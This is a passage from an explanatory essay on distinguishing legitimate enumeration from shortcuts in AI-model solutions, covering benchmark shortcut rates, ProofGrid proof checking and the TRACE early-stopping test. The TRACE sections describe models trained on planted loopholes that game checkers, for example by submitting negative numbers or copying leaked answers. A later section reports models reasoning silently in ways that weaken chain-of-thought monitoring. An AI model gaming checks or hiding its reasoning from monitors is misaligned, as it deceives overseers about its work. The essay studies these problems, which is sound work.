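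By this measure, shortcuts made up 2.2% of solutions to common mathematics problems, 28.3% of those to olympiad problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects. Han and colleagues found a much less clear link with difficulty, perhaps because they had used only hard puzzles. Depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers relied on shortcuts. Problems with short, easily checked answers were especially vulnerable to shortcuts.

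The shortcuts can change which model looks best. GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the questions correctly and Kimi-K3 46.9%. Without the answers judged to be shortcuts, GPT-5.5 falls to 38.0% and Kimi-K3 to 41.7%.

These rates depend on what each problem was "meant to test", which is sometimes debatable. In the paper's main mathematical example, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the number's sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby and found the six primes. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaces the expected number theory with a search. But a whole number can be split into primes in only one way, so multiplying the six primes proves that they are the answer. The paper's own rules allow a solver to test candidates when the check is conclusive, as it is here. An examiner might still have wanted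 a different method, but the answer is fully supported.

The rates also depend on an automatic judge, which Ren and colleagues tested on 300 solutions marked by experts with PhDs. The experts found shortcuts in about 35% of these solutions and the judge in about 32%, but they agreed on a shortcut in only about 22%. The judge missed more than a third of the shortcuts the experts found, so Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds. But the experts had accepted about a third of the solutions the judge flagged. For a model that rarely takes shortcuts, these false alarms could outnumber the misses and make the rate too high.

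Ren and colleagues did not let a model judge its own solutions. When they tried a panel without this restriction, it agreed with the experts slightly more often (77.7% compared with 75.4%). This is mildly reassuring about Han and colleagues' use of o3, though the two studies asked their judges different questions.

Models may also search because they are good at it. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) tested models on networks of points and lines. On one set of large networks, GPT-5 mini scored 77% on tasks that called for systematic enumeration and only about 10% on those that called for intuition. Code widens this advantage. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of problems that combine mathematics with programming, notes that a model can sometimes try strategies in code instead of working out which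 one is right.

Ren and colleagues also tried an instruction that discouraged shortcuts and allowed the model to give no answer if it couldn't derive one. On a set of hard mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, and the model declined to answer 27.3% of the time. Correct answers with a derivation that the judge considered sound fell from 41.2% to 35.2%, which accounts for 6.0 of the 13.3 percentage points of lost accuracy. The other 7.3 points had come from shortcuts.

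## How to tell legitimate enumeration from a shortcut

Someone who judges a solution by reading it can miss a shortcut or mistake legitimate enumeration for one, and the automatic judge used by Ren and colleagues made both errors. Narrower tests check something specific, such as whether the solver covered every case or whether the method still works on a larger problem. Each of these tests also misses some shortcuts and would fail some solvers who did nothing wrong.

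### Coverage

A solver that gets 428 by counting can also report which numbers it tested, how many there were and what the test was. A grader can then catch some mistakes without knowing the answer. For example, if a loop stops one number too soon and returns 427, the grader can see that it ran 998 tests instead of 999.

Showing full coverage can be quick. ProofGrid, the benchmark introduced in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, includes 400 exercises in proving that a conclusion follows from some premises. Three quarters of them involve at most three basic statements, which can be true or false in at most eight combinations. One exercise gives four facts about the statements A, B and C:

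- If B and C are both true or both false, then C is true, and either B is true or A is false.
- If B is true, so is A.
- If A is true, so are B and C.
- If A is true, so is B, and either C is false or A is true.

The task is to prove that A and C are true. If A is true, the third fact rules out three of the four combinations, leaving the one where B and C are also true. If A is false, the second fact rules out the two combinations where B is true, the fourth rules out the one where only C is true, and the first rules out the one where all three are false. This covers all eight combinations, and A and C are true in the only one left.

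Complete coverage doesn't show that the solver applied the right test to each case or searched the right space. If the problem asks for numbers divisible by 3 *or* 7, a loop that tests for divisibility by 3 *and* 7 still covers all 999 numbers, but it returns 47, which is the wrong answer. Similarly, a model that lists the eastbound trains by name covers every train in the puzzle, but that isn't enough if the task was about trains in general.

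Lander and Parkin's counterexample to Euler's conjecture would still hold if their program had skipped some smaller numbers, but a grader who always demanded coverage would then reject it. That grader would also reject the program that coloured the Pythagorean triples, because it visited only a tiny fraction of the colourings. The program had a valid reason for skipping the rest, and such a reason should count as coverage.

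### Enlargement

If the limit in the divisibility problem rises from 999 to 10¹², inclusion–exclusion still needs only three divisions:

333,333,333,333 + 142,857,142,857 − 47,619,047,619 = 428,571,428,571.

Enumeration needs a trillion tests. A model would need ten trillion tokens to write them out at ten tokens each, which is infeasible. But a program that runs a billion tests a second would finish in about 17 minutes, so a grader who wants to rule out brute-force loops has to limit computing time or choose a much larger number.

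Even then, a right answer doesn't show that the solver knows the formula. A solver could run a loop up to 10³, 10⁴, 10⁵ and 10⁶, get 428, 4,285, 42,857 and 428,571, and extend the pattern of digits. This gives the right answer at 10¹², but at 10⁸ it gives 42,857,142 when the true count is 42,857,143.

The shortcut of multiplying the limit by 3/7 and rounding also gives the correct count at 10¹². It fails at 1,000,000,000,005, where it gives 428,571,428,574 and the correct count is one less. It is right for 13 of every 21 limits, so it would often pass a test that used only one larger limit. It would pass a test of ten randomly chosen limits less than 1% of the time.

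A solver may also switch methods. Looping to 999 is quick and hard to get wrong, so a solver that knows inclusion–exclusion might sensibly use a loop for the small problem and the formula for the large one. Success at 10¹² is therefore no evidence of how the solver got 428, though it strongly suggests that the solver can manage without enumeration, which may be all an examiner wants to know.

Failure on the larger problem is just as easy to misread. A loop that can't finish at a quintillion has still proved the answer for 999. Some tasks have no larger version, such as testing the 1,482 arrangements in the four colour proof or checking a counterexample. The size of a counterexample's search space can suggest how somebody found it, as Tao's count did for the Jacobian map, but doesn't affect whether it is valid.

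New cases test a proposed rule better than bigger ones do. The stored counts for 10, 21 and 999 fail at 22, and a list of trains fails on the first new eastbound train. The renaming test for the train puzzles is a limited version of this test because it changes only the names.

### Justification

Another approach is to ask the solver to defend its answer. ProofGrid uses 300 short formal proofs, half of them faulty, to measure how much difference this makes. A model has to decide whether each proof is correct. If it rejects one, it must identify the first faulty line, classify the error and describe it.

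| Model | Right verdict | Right verdict, with the error identified where there was one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 92% |
| o3 | 92% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 23% |

Only the 150 faulty proofs require an explanation, so they account for the whole difference. For o3, the difference of ten percentage points is about 30 proofs that it correctly rejected without properly identifying the first error. GPT-4o's 51% is what random guessing would achieve, and its score fell by more than half when explanations were required.

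The scoring is stricter on rejecting a proof than on accepting one. A model gets nothing if it points to a genuine error that isn't the first, or if it misclassifies the right error, but it never has to justify accepting a proof. Llama accepted 84% of the proofs, and whenever an accepted proof was correct, it got full marks without giving a reason.

Some explanations contradicted the verdicts they were meant to support. GPT-4.1 rejected a correct proof, then rechecked the steps in the space for describing the error and concluded that there was no error and the space should be empty. Models also sometimes rejected correct proofs they had written themselves. A poor defence is therefore weak evidence that the original answer was a shortcut, because the same model may reason well one time and badly the next.

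A demand for justification can expose a gap in a proof, as it does in GPT-5's attempt at the exercise about A, B and C. GPT-5 tried to prove A from the fact that either C is false or A is true. That requires showing that A holds even if C is false, but GPT-5 simply asserted A in that case. The conclusion does follow from the premises, but GPT-5 had not shown it. Checking all eight combinations of truth values would have justified the answer better than this attempt at a more elegant proof.

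The form in which a model must defend its answer also matters. When models had to write proofs for the 400 exercises, a strict checker accepted 60% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs, while a version that overlooked minor slips accepted 94%. In one otherwise sound proof, Gemini misread how the formal language groups a chain of statements joined by "and". Across 24 models, the strict checker lowered scores by an average of 19 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 lost only six points, so stronger models may be less likely to fail over minor slips.

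A solver can also find its justification afterwards. Suppose it has guessed from five totals that the first *n* cubes add up to (*n*(*n* + 1)/2)². If someone asks for a proof, it can add the next cube and rearrange:

(*n*(*n* + 1)/2)² + (*n* + 1)³ = ((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2)².

So if the formula holds for one value of *n*, it holds for the next, and it holds for *n* = 1. The answer now has a proof, which is what most people asking for it would care about. But anyone studying how the model found the formula could mistake this proof for the original reasoning.

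### Early stopping

A model that copies an answer doesn't need the reasoning it writes. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build a test called TRACE, described in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* They cut a finished chain of thought short at several points and make the model answer immediately from what remains. On mathematics problems, they sample five answers at each cut and record the share that pass. The score is the area under the curve of this share plotted against the percentage of the reasoning kept. It is close to 1 if the model could have passed from the start and close to 0 if it needed nearly all of its reasoning.

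Small open models trained on tasks with planted loopholes provided known examples of cheating. In one set of mathematics problems, the correct answer appeared before the question, disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. One set of programming tasks included the solution with an instruction not to use it, and another rewarded any program that contained the word "else".

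The researchers could then tell fairly reliably which passes depended on a loophole. Where the prompt gave the answer away, they substituted a wrong answer and checked whether the model failed. Where the checker was faulty, they rescored the response with a correct one. TRACE doesn't use this information. It flags a response whose score is above the same model's average before training.

Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with a larger language model that checked the reasoning for signs of cheating. They used the F1 score, which reaches 1 only if a detector flags every cheat and nothing else. For a model with 3 billion parameters trained on leaked answers, TRACE scored close to 1 in mathematics, while the larger model levelled off at about 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model less than 0.1. TRACE also rose above 0.8 in mathematics when only a quarter or a half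 of the training problems had a loophole.

The negative-number loophole shows why the reader struggled. On a problem about arranging books on a shelf, the model reached 115,200 and then submitted −115,200. Its reasoning looked ordinary apart from the minus sign. But models trained on this loophole also gave negative answers when the researchers cut their reasoning short, so they could pass almost from the start of their reasoning.

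TRACE relies on the assumption that cheating takes less effort than solving the problem, but brute force often takes more. A model that writes out all 999 divisibility tests can't be sure of the count until the end, so it should get a low score and pass as honest, although it could guess correctly halfway through by doubling the count of 214 to get 428. Passing it is right because the enumeration is complete. But a model that tries candidates until one satisfies a weak checker would also get a low score, since it finds the passing answer late. TRACE can therefore pass long enumeration as honest whether or not it is legitimate.

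One of the paper's examples looks like such a search. The model tries several pairs of small numbers in an equation, finds none that works, and submits −1, which the faulty checker accepts. If the model would have given a negative number at any point, the trials didn't affect whether it passed, and TRACE should catch it. If the trials had produced the answer that passed, TRACE would probably have missed it. TRACE measures whether the model needed its written reasoning to pass, not whether that reasoning was good.

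The most obvious false positive is a solver that finds the answer early and keeps checking it, as DeepSeek-R1 did with the seating puzzle. Wang and colleagues recognise this weakness and suggest measuring it on questions without loopholes. They also found that models relied less on their written reasoning when trained on multiple-choice questions and similar puzzles, where a guess can pass immediately. The cut-off is also crude, because some of the original model's honest answers must score above that model's average.

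Mistakes of this kind matter more when cheating is rare. Suppose 5% of answers are shortcuts, and a test catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of honest answers. Then only about a third of flagged answers are shortcuts. If the score were used as a penalty in training, Wang and colleagues expect that a model would learn to cheat in ways that show up only in its full reasoning, though they did not test this.

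### Reading the trace

If a model writes "3 yes, 4 no, 5 no, 6 yes" and continues to 999, a reader can confirm each verdict and look for gaps without trusting the model. The list therefore supports the answer, 428, even if the model got it some other way. But the list is reliable evidence of how the model got 428 only to the extent that it reflects the process the model used.

A trace can also reveal too little searching, as when Claude tried one set of numbers on the Putnam problem and then announced that no solution existed. A trace that contains no trials reveals much less, because the model may have reasoned its way to the answer, remembered it, or searched without writing the search down.

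Traces are most informative when the shortcut requires some reasoning. Wang and colleagues disguised a leaked answer by replacing, for example, 12 with 3 × 3 + 3. Their largest reader caught models that used the more complicated hints, because the models had to write out the arithmetic, but it often missed models that used a plain hint. Readers also did worse on stronger models, whose written reasoning was more convincing.

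An honest solver could fail this test because its reasoning looks clumsy. The reader's instructions defined hacking as using patterns or shortcuts instead of showing real understanding, and listed guessing as something to watch for. A reader who followed them literally might flag a solver for enumerating every case, or for trying small cases before finding a proof.

Visible reasoning is also becoming a weaker guide. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body where they work, measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that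 would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for the models tested earlier.

These times estimate how hard the problems are for people. They don't show how many cases a model can check silently, and a problem that takes a student 40 minutes may involve no enumeration. But they do mean that when a short solution shows no search, we can be less confident than before that the model didn't search. They also make early stopping a less reliable test, because a model that can solve a problem without writing anything will pass at the first cut even if it is honest.

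The trend may continue. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without a written chain of thought as their initial training improves. Recent models are also better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to, but the Institute found in tests that they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, so a very long written search may still be hard to hide. When a model searches by running a program, the record is the code and its output, and a grader can rerun the code if the system has saved them.

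### The tests applied to four solvers

The table applies these tests to four solvers. The first loops from 1 to 999 and answers 428. The second finds the four fifth powers that refute Euler's conjecture. The third gives the sum of the first quintillion cubes, using a formula it guessed from five totals. The fourth names the eastbound trains, although the task was to find a rule.

| Test | Complete search | Found counterexample | Unproved pattern | List of cases |
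|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Passes | Fails if the search skipped cases, but doesn't need to pass | Fails | Passes on the trains shown |
| Enlargement or new cases | Fails when the loop becomes too long | Nothing to enlarge | Passes | Fails |
| Justification | Passes | Passes | Fails, unless the solver finds a proof | Passes for the labels, but not as a rule |
| Early stopping | Looks honest | Looks honest if the numbers turn up late | Looks honest if the pattern turns up late | Looks like a shortcut |
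| Reading the trace | Shows the tests, if written out | Shows the failed attempts, if written out | Shows the missing proof, if written out | May show copying |

The entries for early stopping are predictions, because Wang and colleagues tested planted loopholes and not these kinds of search.

No single row is enough to accept the first two answers and reject the others. The counterexample can fail the coverage test, while the list can pass it. The complete search fails the enlargement test, but the guessed formula passes. Checking for early stopping probably catches the list but not the formula, and a trace helps only if the model wrote down what it did. Justification comes closest, but the list can be justified if it only has to give each train the right label.

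A grader can tell legitimate enumeration from a shortcut by asking for a justification of the answer and, if the task called for a general rule, also testing the answer on cases the solver hasn't seen. The loop and the counterexample both have a sound justification, and neither task called for a rule, so they need no further test. The cube formula fails because it has no proof. The list fails on new trains because it labels every unfamiliar train as westbound. If half the new trains go east, it has about one chance in a thousand of labelling all ten in a sample correctly.

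Whether to test an answer on new cases depends on the request, not the solver's method. A table offered to the scientist as a rule should be tested with a limit of 1,000, but the caretaker's sticker count doesn't need such a test. Covering every case is one way to justify an answer about a finite set, and a counterexample is justified by checking it directly.

This combination can still fail an honest solver when the examples don't settle which rule is right. In the smallest train puzzle, a train with a red car goes east and a train with a blue car goes west. Both "trains with a red car go east" and "trains without a blue car go east" fit these examples. A new train with only a green car goes west under the first rule and east under the second, so a grader who uses it to catch solvers who only listed train names will also fail a solver who found the other reasonable rule. A fairer test would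 use only new trains on which the reasonable rules agree, such as a second train with a red car and no blue one. That train goes east under both rules, but not under a list of names.
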